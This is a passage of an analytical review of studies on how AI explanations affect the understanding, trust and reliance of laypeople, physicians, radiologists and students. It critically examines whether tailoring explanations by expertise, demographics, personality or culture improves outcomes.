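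Following the AI more often was still a good strategy on average. Someone who always accepted the classifier's answer would have been right on 83.3% of images, while laypeople with its help averaged 75.8%. Based on the table, out of every 1,000 images, laypeople would get about 40 more right with text explanations than with the bare prediction among those the classifier got right, and about 11 fewer among those it got wrong. If people responded to the advice the same way however accurate the classifier was, text explanations would still beat the bare prediction as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time.

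This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but mistaking a harmless mole for melanoma may lead to an unnecessary appointment, while missing a melanoma may leave a cancer untreated. Across all four forms of advice, the AI's help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could be due to chance. A designer who cared mainly about missed cancers would need to know how each form affected accuracy on melanomas, and might not choose the one with the highest average accuracy.

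### How well did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the classifier was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points with any form of advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that experience protected them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced readers "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

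This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Suppose a physician wrongly thinks a rash is eczema, and the classifier wrongly suggests psoriasis. If she switches to psoriasis, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the classifier's wrong diagnoses.

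Physicians also made little use of correct advice. With the classifier's help, they put the right disease first in about 33% of cases, although the classifier was right in 79%. Even if all their correct answers were in cases the classifier got right, they failed to put its diagnosis first in more than half of those cases. The right disease was among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases, so many did list it second or third. Their apparent resistance to errors may therefore partly be a reluctance to change their first choice.

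The text may have added to this reluctance. When the classifier was right, physicians who read the text gained 10 points less than those who saw only the prediction, although this difference was not statistically significant. Yet clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey liked language-model text more than any other form.

The text did help physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without any AI help. A doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so a hospital that removed the text to get more correct first diagnoses might lose some appropriate referrals. Among laypeople, the text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the classifier was wrong.

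### What the medical students add

The difference between laypeople and physicians could come from their different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if she was right on some of the cases that the classifier got right but on none that it got wrong. After adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

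This comparison removes the difference in tasks, but its definition of deference can include people who ignored the classifier. The classifier was wrong on only two or three of each person's 12 cases. A doctor who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those cases wrong. If she did, she would probably be labelled deferential. Students who know less medicine would get the label more often for the same reason. The result could therefore mean that training protects people from bad advice, but a simpler explanation is that trained people know more diagnoses.

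Physicians' responses also depended on whether they saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Among physicians who read language-model text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. The researchers assigned the order at random, so differences in knowledge are a less likely explanation. But each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Accuracy in the second round was about the same with either order.

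Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite research on earlier diagnostic software which found that suggestions improve accuracy when doctors see them before forming a hypothesis and have little effect afterwards. The better order may depend on whether doctors are more likely to miss a disease or to accept a wrong suggestion.

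### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, did better with explanations than without them. This is evidence against a simple rule of giving explanations only to laypeople. It also does not fit the expertise reversal effect found in teaching, which would suggest that experts do best without explanations.

In one study, 101 US radiologists reviewed 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI help. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The standard answer averaged 63 words and gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third explained step by step how the patient's symptoms and scans led to a single diagnosis.

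Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the standard answer by 7.2 points, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

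Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% for the standard answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. Spitzer and colleagues used two analyses to try to separate the effect of format from the quality of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but they found no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. They point out that the second analysis drops the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

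How often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 tells us more about the effect of the explanations:

| GPT-4's answer | Standard answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

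For the list, the table counts only agreement with the first diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list agreed with wrong diagnoses far more often than the others did. So experts can be very susceptible to bad advice, and its format can make a large difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's errors. The table shows that it did better than the list but not the standard answer, since radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with either step-by-step reasoning or the standard answer. Radiologists also accepted right diagnoses as readily when the step-by-step explanation was faulty as when it was sound. They may have been judging the diagnosis against the scan and paying less attention to the reasoning.

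Step-by-step reasoning was the best format for both general radiologists and subspecialists. Among the 57 who practised general radiology, it did better than the list and probably better than the standard answer. Among the 66 with a subspecialty, tested only on cases from their own field, step-by-step reasoning added 13.0 points compared with working alone, while the standard answer added 7.9 and the list 3.7. Some radiologists belonged to both groups. Results were similar for doctors with more and less than 12 years' experience.

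Other studies of specialists also suggest that adding explanations to predictions can help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Accuracy here is the average of the rates at which they correctly recognised melanomas and harmless moles. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some would do worse by chance even if explanations helped everyone equally, so this result alone doesn't justify withholding explanations from those 20. Researchers would have to retest the dermatologists to see whether the same ones did worse again.

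Much of the improvement can still come from predictions alone. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7.

The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were working outside their specialty, while these dermatologists and radiologists were working within theirs. The explanations also differed, since GPT-4V wrote brief reasons for another model's diagnosis and GPT-4 generated reasoning that led to its own. Either difference could explain why the physicians did best with the prediction alone and the radiologists with a long explanation. "Expert" is therefore too broad a category for choosing an explanation, even within medicine.

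### What experts and laypeople look for

An explanation can match what a doctor knows about disease without being faithful to the model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested which of these qualities 22 computer science students and 22 doctors used to decide whether to trust a model.

In one task, models used chest X-rays to distinguish pneumonia from pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung), and the doctors were the experts. In another, models distinguished male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught only the students how to tell the butterflies apart, so the students were the experts. Switching the experts makes it easier to separate the effect of knowing the subject from other differences between doctors and students.

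Each explanation combined a heat map with a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers invented both so they could vary them independently. The map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and the score was very high or very low. The researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate, then asked them whether they would recommend each one, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows the average effect of each change on that rating.

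| Task and group | Relevant instead of irrelevant region | High instead of low faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies, students (taught) | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Butterflies, doctors (untaught) | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| X-rays, doctors | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| X-rays, students | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Experts in both tasks judged the map mainly by whether it highlighted the region they would have looked at themselves. One doctor described checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". In a third task, a short lesson on distinguishing two butterfly species was enough to make both groups judge the map by whether it highlighted what they had learned to look for.

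Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness instead, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The faithfulness score had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four comparisons among laypeople, when doctors judged butterfly models whose maps highlighted the wrong region. It had no clear effect on students judging X-rays. Laypeople could use faithfulness only because the researchers gave them a score for it. Someone using a phone to read about a mole would usually have no such score and might judge the explanation by how well it was written.

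Experts' habit of judging a model by the region its map highlights has advantages and risks. A doctor who sees that a model has focused on the patient's shoulder to diagnose pneumonia has good reason to be suspicious. But if the map is unfaithful, the model may have used the lung, and the doctor will reject it by mistake. An unfaithful map that highlights the lung can also make a model that relied on the shoulder look sensible. Doctors still rated models more highly when the map highlighted the right region, even if its faithfulness score was very low.

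Tailoring explanations until doctors trust them would therefore tend to produce maps that highlight what doctors expect, as in Schneider and Handali's bird example. The doctors would trust the model more but be less likely to discover its faults. Han and colleagues propose teaching people how to interpret explanations and developing simple measures of faithfulness. Both proposals could help experts and laypeople without a separate explanation for each group.

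### Do these results justify tailoring?

Xu told Zewe that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The skin experiments don't quite test this, because the researchers prompted GPT-4V to write for a layperson in one experiment and for a medical reader with basic knowledge of dermatology in the other. Neither the laypeople nor the physicians read the other group's version, so we can't tell whether the wording suited its readers.

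The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much choosing the form of advice by expertise would improve accuracy. Suppose that half of an app's users are laypeople and half are physicians, and that both gain as much as they did in the experiments. Giving laypeople the text and physicians the bare prediction would raise accuracy by an average of 16.75 points, compared with 15.3 if everyone got the bare prediction. The difference of about 1.5 points would come entirely from laypeople.

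Even this small gain is uncertain. The text's advantage over the bare prediction was 11 points greater for laypeople than for physicians. Based on the standard errors in the preprint, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the text helped both groups equally. The groups also did different tasks, so even a real difference might have nothing to do with expertise.

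The case for tailoring also depends on which outcome matters. In the table, average accuracy was highest with text for laypeople and with the bare prediction for physicians. If the aim is instead to limit the harm when the classifier is wrong, the bare prediction is also best for laypeople, because it lowered their accuracy least, and both groups would get the same format. Xu and colleagues instead suggest similar images for laypeople, because comparing pictures takes more active thought. But when the classifier was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 17.0 points with similar images, slightly more than the 14.6 points with the bare prediction.

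The medical students are a fairer test because they saw the same cases and the same four forms of advice as the physicians. Xu and colleagues report no sign in the students' results that the task favoured particular explanations. If no form was clearly better for students, a teaching hospital could show them the prediction alone, which suited the physicians, and would not need to tailor advice by seniority.

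None of these studies compared people given an explanation chosen for their level of expertise with people given the best generic one. Spitzer and colleagues come closest to identifying a good generic explanation, since step-by-step reasoning ranked first for both generalists and subspecialists. The differences between laypeople and physicians are a good reason to test medical software on both groups before release, but they don't yet show that the groups need different versions.

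## Do age, gender, culture or personality predict which explanation works?

Developers often have users' age, gender and country even when they know nothing about their training, and they can estimate personality with a questionnaire. Tailoring would be easy if these characteristics predicted which explanation works. Two studies, each with 149 people, tested many of them together and found that few matter. Research on recommender systems reports more effects, but mostly on what people think of explanations.

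Personality here usually means the Big Five traits: conscientiousness, openness (curiosity about new ideas), extraversion, agreeableness (being cooperative and good-natured) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods).

### Age and openness in the toxic-comment study

Nimmo and colleagues gave all participants the same explanations. Their software labelled online comments as toxic or non-toxic, highlighted the ten words with the largest LIME scores and showed those scores in a bar chart. Participants had 20 minutes to check up to 100 comments, and could correct a label or change a word's weight. They then answered 12 questions about how the system worked, worth 15 points, and rated their own understanding and their trust. Self-rated understanding had almost no correlation (0.01) with scores on the questions.

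The researchers tested whether eight characteristics (age, gender, AI experience and the Big Five personality traits) predicted four outcomes: engagement, perceived understanding, objective understanding and trust. Only age and openness reliably predicted objective understanding. Scores were about 0.6 points lower for every additional ten years of age and about 0.5 points lower for every additional point of openness on a seven-point scale. Men's and women's scores differed by about 0.1 points. Age and the five personality traits together explained 11% of the variation in scores.

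With 32 relationships to test, one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The link with age remains significant after correcting for that many tests, but the link with openness doesn't. Age is still a poor way to sort readers. If ages and scores both follow a bell curve, a designer who used age to guess who would score in the bottom half would be right only about 58% of the time, below the 67% that tailoring needed to break even in the earlier example of novices and experts.

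It is also unclear whether the older participants struggled with the explanations or with the software, because some of the questions were about the interface, such as how to add a word or adjust a weight. Nimmo and colleagues ask what designs would help older users, but they can't answer this from their own study because it tested only one design.

They suspect that the result for openness comes from poor measurement, because their questionnaire had only two questions for each trait and earlier research had found it weakest on openness. Neuroticism scores also rose with conscientiousness (a correlation of 0.39), which is odd because anxious people usually rate themselves as less organised. High scores on the neuroticism scale may therefore have meant calm rather than anxious. If so, people who described themselves more favourably on any of the five traits tended to understand the system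 slightly less well, which might reflect how they fill in questionnaires more than anything about openness.

With 149 participants, Nimmo and colleagues can't rule out small effects, because a study of that size will usually detect a correlation of 0.23 or more but will detect one of 0.1 less than a quarter of the time. They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should focus on larger groups, such as data scientists, subject experts and auditors.

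### Longer questionnaires and a round without AI

In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on these measurements. They gave participants a 44-question personality test, tested their AI literacy with ten questions as well as asking about their experience, and recorded their decisions before showing them any AI advice.

Participants guessed whether each of eight people from the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They guessed first using only a table of facts, such as occupation and weekly hours, then again with a model's prediction and a SHAP chart. On average, they changed 34% of their answers. The researchers counted 22% of cases as inappropriate reliance, meaning that participants either switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one or kept a wrong answer when the model was right.

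The researchers found no clear effects when they analysed demographics, experience and personality separately with linear models, which assume straight-line relationships. When they analysed all three together, people who did better on the AI test were slightly more confident in the model, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 6 for each extra correct answer.

Khadar and colleagues then tried models that can fit curves and let the effects of some traits vary with experience. The table shows how much of the variation in each outcome the full models explained, after adjusting for their complexity.

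| Outcome | Linear model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust in the AI | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| Change in confidence in one's own answers | 1.1% | 22.9% |
| Confidence in the AI | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| Share of answers changed | Not given | 0.2% |
| Inappropriate reliance | Not given | None |

In the flexible models, conscientiousness predicted how much people's confidence changed. The curve rose sharply, dipped, and then rose slightly. Neuroticism predicted changes in trust, but its effect depended on how many hours people had spent on machine learning. Khadar and colleagues find this intuitive, because an anxious person might doubt either the AI or her own knowledge. But those doubts would affect trust in opposite ways, so almost any result would fit the explanation.

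The flexible models contained 70 terms across the five outcomes. Twelve were statistically significant, more than the three or four expected by chance, but none would remain significant after correction for 70 tests. The researchers present these analyses as exploratory, and the results would need to be confirmed in another sample.

The bottom two rows of the table matter more for tailoring than the top three because they concern what people did. Even when the model allowed for curved relationships, the characteristics explained almost none of the differences in behaviour. A flexible model with fewer characteristics had linked higher AI-test scores to less inappropriate reliance, but the link disappeared when the researchers added the other characteristics.

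The study's design may have made such effects hard to find. The researchers chose borderline cases, and the model was wrong on four of the eight, although its overall accuracy was about 88%. Khadar and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been guessing, and traits would not predict random guesses. They also invited back only those who got at least half of the AI test right, which excluded the people who might have needed the most help and reduced the variation in AI literacy.

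The study also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction, because everyone saw both together. Some people may have changed their answers simply because they had a second look. The researchers didn't test understanding, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the link with age.

### Gender and interest in explanations

Gender had little effect in either study, but according to Khadar and colleagues, Reeder and colleagues found in 2023 that its effect on comprehension and preferences depended on experience with AI. Gender and experience are both facts about the reader, so a designer can't infer from this interaction which explanation to give to experienced women or inexperienced men.

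*User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, which Khadar and colleagues say contradicts this finding, measured whether people chose to see an explanation. Tran, Felfernig and colleagues showed 553 people a recommended restaurant, tour or apartment, with a button that revealed the reasons for it. Between 56% and 71% of people clicked, depending on the product and the type of explanation. Neither gender nor nationality (Vietnamese or European) reliably predicted who did. People can be equally curious about an explanation and still differ in how well they understand it, so both findings could be right. The researchers didn't analyse age because about 94% of the participants were students.

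Nationality did predict how much people liked the recommendations themselves. On a five-point scale, Vietnamese participants rated the restaurants 4.0 on average and Europeans rated them 3.4. For apartments, the averages were 4.0 and 3.0. A company that measured only satisfaction could easily mistake a difference like this for evidence that Europeans need different explanations.

### Personality in recommender systems

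The best evidence that personality affects which explanation people rate more highly comes from a study of a health app. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues studied 262 people who had experienced chronic pain. The app recommended exercises and lessons, and explained its recommendations with either a text or a visual summary of what the user had entered. Participants then used a version that combined the two.

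People with a low need for cognition trusted the combined version more than the single format, by 1.9 points out of 100, while those with a high need for cognition trusted it 4.0 points less. Ratings of transparency and usefulness followed the same pattern. This crossover interaction is small. If users were split evenly between the two groups, giving each group the version it trusted more would raise average trust by only 0.9 points compared with giving everyone the single format.

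Both groups nevertheless said they preferred the combined version, with averages of 4.0 and 4.1 on a scale where 5 meant a strong preference for it. A designer who tailored explanations by trust would therefore give people with a high need for cognition the version they liked less. The study didn't test understanding, so we can't tell which version would have served them better. The three differences were also only modestly significant, and the researchers had tested ten.

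Szymanski and colleagues also measured how easily people are satisfied in general. Easily satisfied people rated their trust at 71.5, compared with 56.4 for the others, and gave higher ratings on every other quality. This trait had a much larger effect than need for cognition, but it mostly predicts who will give high ratings regardless of which explanation they see.

The effect of personality can also depend on the setting. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Alslaity and Tran on persuasive explanations in online shopping and film recommendations. For most persuasion strategies, people with the same personality trait responded differently in the two settings. A rule for tailoring explanations to personality that works for shopping might therefore fail for films.

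Earlier research had linked agreeableness to more trust in AI, but in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, more agreeable people relied on the AI less. These results don't strictly conflict, because trust and reliance are different outcomes. But a designer who expected agreeable users to over-rely on AI and gave them extra warnings might be warning the wrong people.

### How often researchers check

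Wardatzky and colleagues surveyed 124 papers on explanations in recommender systems, published between 2017 and 2022 and covering 158 user studies. Researchers often recorded who took part but seldom analysed whether it made a difference:

| Characteristic | Studies that recorded it | Studies that analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 114 | 4 |
| Country or region | 74 | 1 |
| Education | 51 | 4 |
| Need for cognition | 11 | 8 |
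| Openness | 10 | 3 |
| Neuroticism | 8 | 5 |

Gender was similar to age: 105 studies recorded it, but only six papers provided usable results. These low numbers mean that we know little about the effects of demographics, not that the effects are small. Researchers who give a personality test usually plan to use the results.

The survey found 165 results on whether a user's characteristics mattered, and a little under half showed an effect. This is far more than chance would produce, but researchers may be more likely to mention a characteristic when it makes a difference. Many of the results also come from the same few papers. Most results on need for cognition showed no effect. Two papers found that neuroticism affected how persuasive people found explanations, and one found that it didn't. Two others found that neuroticism had no effect on how people rated an explanation's quality.

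The surveyed papers on the Big Five traits tested only whether the traits affected an explanation's persuasiveness or perceived quality, not how well it helped people choose. The positive findings on personality therefore don't conflict with the weak results of Nimmo and Khadar, because the two concern different outcomes.

The samples make age especially hard to study. Most had an average age between 20 and 40, and one study of 310 people had only 13 over 55. Studies like these would be unlikely to detect any problems that explanations cause for people in their seventies.

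### Culture

Of the surveyed participants whose country is known, 44% lived in the United States, and very few lived in Africa, South America or South-East Asia. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) reviews more than 200 user studies of explainable AI and similarly finds that most sampled people from wealthy Western countries, and that researchers often drew conclusions about users in general.

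The review also collects research on cultural differences that might affect explanations. In one comparison from 2014, Malaysians preferred more detailed explanations of uncertain situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones. If the same were true of AI recommendations, the two groups would prefer different levels of detail. Other studies found that people in Western countries tend to sort objects by rules and people in East Asia by overall similarity. The review suggests that Western users might therefore prefer explanations that state a rule, and East Asian users might prefer examples.

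These are reasonable predictions, but they come mostly from psychology experiments that did not involve AI explanations. A user who prefers more detail may not understand it. An average difference between two countries may be a poor guide to a particular user, since people within each country differ too.

Direct comparisons are rare. Of the recommender studies surveyed, only the one by Berkovsky and colleagues analysed location. It found that trust depended on whether participants lived in France, Japan or the United States. Tran and colleagues compared Vietnamese and European participants, but didn't report whether the two groups preferred different types of explanation. Their data could help answer this, because each participant got one of three types, and those who opened the explanation rated it.

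### Could better measurement reveal more?

Khadar and colleagues argue that the mixed results come mainly from measurement problems. The noise in short questionnaires hides real relationships. Linear models can also miss a trait's effect completely. If people with average conscientiousness do best and those at both extremes do worse, a straight line through the data could be flat.

They also point out that studies tend to find effects when explanations teach people about a system, as in tutoring or music recommendation, but not when people use the explanations to make decisions. They recommend comparing these settings separately, following people over time, and learning from records of what people do with explanations instead of relying only on fixed traits.

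Noisy questionnaires do make real effects harder to detect. Suppose each person sees both a chart and a text, and a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with how much better people understand the text than the chart. Researchers would need about 195 people for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. If half of the variation in the questionnaire scores for the trait were noise, the correlation would fall to 0.14 and they would need about 390. But better questionnaires alone can't solve the problem, since Khadar and colleagues used a much longer one and their linear models still found almost nothing.

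Flexible models have the opposite weakness, because they can fit noise as if it were a pattern. The simplest check is to fit the curves to one group of people and see how well they predict another group's responses. If conscientiousness really affects confidence the way Khadar and colleagues found, the same rise and dip should appear in the second group.

Even a curve that passed this check wouldn't justify tailoring. Nimmo and Khadar each tested only one type of explanation, so neither could find out whether a trait changes which explanation is best. A fair test would give each person at least two explanations, on similar cases and in random order, and measure understanding and decisions as well as opinions. It would include easy and hard cases, people who know little about AI, and enough older people to study age. It would also show the AI's prediction alone in some cases, to separate the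 effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction.

The researchers would then use the results to write a rule, such as "give the text to people over 60", and test it on new people, comparing it with giving everyone the single best explanation. If the gain were as small as in the earlier example of novices and experts, this test could require about 2,000 readers. Retesting some of them a few weeks later would show whether the same people still did better with the same explanation.

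## Do people understand more when an explanation is tailored to them?

In several experiments, people learned or understood more with a tailored explanation, but the comparison was often with no explanation or with one they had to open themselves. The best evidence that matching the explanation to the person matters comes from a 2026 experiment that changed only the order of six sentences.

### Which students learned from explanations of hints

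When the constraint-problem tutor from Conati's group predicts that a student is learning little, it gives a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less. In *Toward personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) added a button that led to as many as six pages about the hint. One page showed the arithmetic behind the prediction. For example, a student's actions might match rules with a combined weight of 432 out of 1,383, giving a "lower learning" score of 0.31.

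Students read a textbook chapter on the algorithm that the program teaches, took a test, solved three problems with the program, and took a similar test. The researchers measured each student's improvement as a fraction of the most she could have improved, so going from 10 to 15 out of 20 counts as 0.5. The 24 students who opened explanations averaged 0.49, and the 17 without access to them averaged 0.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, students who opened explanations trusted the hints more and rated them as more helpful.

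Conati and colleagues then checked whether any of 11 traits and abilities changed how explanations affected learning, and only conscientiousness did. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations than without, while more conscientious students tended to learn less with them. This pattern would justify offering explanations only to less conscientious students. The researchers suggest that conscientious students follow hints anyway, while others need a reason to follow them.

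The result may be due to chance, because even if none of the 11 characteristics mattered, at least one would produce a result this strong about one time in three. The researchers also left out six students who could have opened explanations but never did. The others in that group had chosen to read explanations, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways.

Two other characteristics affected how students responded to the explanations, though not how much they learned. Students with a low need for cognition spent less time looking at them. With explanations, strong readers found the hints less confusing and weaker readers found them more confusing. Shorter texts or more pictures might help weaker readers, but the experiment tested only one version of the explanations.

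### Showing explanations to students who skip them

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, built on two of these findings. If less conscientious students benefit from explanations, and students with a low need for cognition tend to skip them, then students low in both traits may be missing out. The researchers kept the content of the explanations but changed how the program delivered them. The first page opened automatically beside the hint. If a student tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, a message appeared with the reason it was worth reading and a prompt to confirm that she wanted to leave. The 27-second threshold was the time that students with a high need for cognition had typically spent on the explanations in the earlier study.

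Everyone in the experiment scored low on both traits. Twenty students who received hints had the new version, and 16 others had the original button.

| | Opens automatically | Original button |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Students who went past the first page | 14 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Average learning gain | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Students with the new version also rated themselves higher on understanding why the program gave hints. The researchers did not test this understanding objectively, because the learning test covered the algorithm, not the hints. Most of the extra attention probably came from the page opening automatically. Of the ten students who saw the box asking them to stay, seven closed the explanation anyway.

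The difference in learning is 2.88 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. In the expertise-reversal studies, extra support helped beginners by about 0.5 standard deviations. An unusually weak control group in Bahel's experiment may account for some of the difference. Students in the 2021 experiment gained 0.45 with no explanations, more than twice as much as Bahel's control group, which had explanations one click away, though the two experiments recruited different kinds of students.

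It is also unclear whether reading the explanations caused the learning. Students who looked at them longer tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.5, but this figure combines both groups, so anything that made the first group learn more would have produced a similar correlation. Two students in the control group spent far longer than anyone else on the later pages, and both learned very little.

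Even if the benefit is real, the experiment can't show that it came from tailoring. All 20 students in the first group got the same version, and nobody with high scores on the two traits took part. Opening explanations automatically may be a better design for everyone. Of the nine control students who never opened an explanation, three said they hadn't noticed the button, which could happen to any student. If missing the button was the main problem, the program could open explanations for everyone and skip the personality test.

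To justify tailoring, researchers would have to test both versions on conscientious students too, and find that these students learn more with the button. The 2021 results suggest that they might, but the only evidence is the conscientiousness finding, which could be due to chance.

### Reasons that match a student's attitude

Hostetter, Conati and colleagues (2023), in *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent*, tailored the wording instead. Their program, Pyrenees, teaches probability. Before most problems, students choose whether to solve it alone, solve it with the program, or read a worked example. When the program's model predicts that another choice would be better, the program recommends it.

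A second model uses the record of a student's work to classify her attitude into one of three categories: students who want to learn as much as possible, students who want to learn efficiently, and students who spend little time and learn little. The program then picks a sentence to match the student's category. When it recommends solving a problem alone, it might tell the first kind of student that this will "reinforce your knowledge" and the second kind that "you will learn more efficiently".

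The researchers randomly assigned 180 computer science students to three versions of the program and analysed results from 144. The table shows average test scores on equivalent questions before and after students used the program.

| Version | Students | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with tailored reasons | 39 | 73.1% | 81.4% | +8.3 |
| Recommendations only | 56 | 76.7% | 79.2% | +2.5 |
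| No recommendations | 49 | 75.3% | 76.3% | +1.0 |

After adjusting for starting scores, students who got tailored reasons improved significantly more than students who got recommendations alone or no recommendations, and they spent no more time on the problems. When the researchers included six harder questions from the final test, the advantage over recommendations alone remained significant, but the advantage over no recommendations did not.

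This experiment shows that tailored reasons were better than no reasons. Pyrenees already had generic reasons, such as "The AI agent thinks you should solve this problem yourself to improve learning", but no group received them. Perhaps any reason would have persuaded students to take the recommendations seriously. A fourth group given the generic reasons could have tested this, and a fifth could have received reasons meant for students with a different attitude.

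Hostetter and colleagues also found that the benefit of tailoring varied with three of the Big Five personality traits. But students given tailored reasons improved the most on average, whether they scored high or low on each trait. The researchers therefore see no need to tailor explanations to personality as well, though they want more data before ruling it out.

### The same six sentences in a different order

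Munduku and Elsa Negre, of Paris-Dauphine University, ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of matching an explanation to its reader. They had 122 people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation came with six sentences, and only their order varied.

The researchers worked out each person's order from things she had written earlier:

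1. She read about an outdoor activity, a meal-kit service, a phone plan and a cleaning service, and wrote freely about how she saw each one. Each description contained six facts, which covered the price, how to get there or get access, what the offer included, what the experience would be like, when it was available, and the terms of use.
2. Software split her texts into sentences and measured how similar each was in meaning to each fact. If at least one sentence was similar enough, the fact counted as mentioned. Its weight was its highest similarity divided by the total for all the facts she mentioned. Suppose price scored 0.80, access 0.70 and availability 0.50, and she did not mention the others. The weights would be 40%, 35% and 25%.
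3. The software averaged the weights over her four texts, after putting them on a common scale, and ranked the six kinds of fact.
4. A language model identified which facts she tended to mention in the same sentence. The pair that occurred together most often went side by side. In the paper's example, price ranks first and access last, but the person often mentions them together, so access moves up to second place.

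The last step changed only 28 of the 122 orders, so the explanation usually began with what the person had written about most clearly and ended with what they had mentioned least or not at all.

Each participant later read four recommendations. One used her own order, one used another participant's, and one used a population order calculated from the average weights of the other 121 people. Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, chose the order for the fourth after receiving her profile and the six sentences. Participants read for as long as they liked, typically about 40 seconds. The sentences then disappeared, and participants answered one question about a single fact and another that required combining facts.

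| Order | All questions correct | Single fact | Combining facts | Agreed that they understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 86.5% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| Another person's | 66.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 32.8% |
| Population | 63.9% | 68.9% | 59.0% | 34.4% |
| Chosen by the language model | 73.0% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 44.3% |

People understood significantly more with their own order than with any of the other three, but they were not detectably more likely to accept the recommendation.

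The comparison with another person's order is a mismatched control, which neither Bahel nor Hostetter had. The first two rows of the table contain the same 122 orders and the same sentences, so neither clearer orders nor better writing can explain the difference. Participants also didn't know whose order they were reading. The most likely cause is therefore the match between the order and the reader.

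The experiment is less informative about the gain from tailoring, which has to be measured against the best generic explanation. The population order was effectively generic, because leaving one person out of 122 hardly changes an average. But it did no better than a stranger's order, so it was probably not the best generic order. Six sentences can go in 720 orders, and a good editor might find one that works well for most people. To measure the gain, researchers would first have to test several such orders and then compare the best one with people's own orders.

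The language model, Mistral 7B, had the same profile as the fixed rule and could also read the recommendation, yet its orders worked less well overall than the rule's. For the concert, its orders led to 78.3% correct, compared with 73.4% for people's own orders, but this difference could be chance. Mistral 7B is far behind current models, so the result doesn't show that language models in general are bad at this task.

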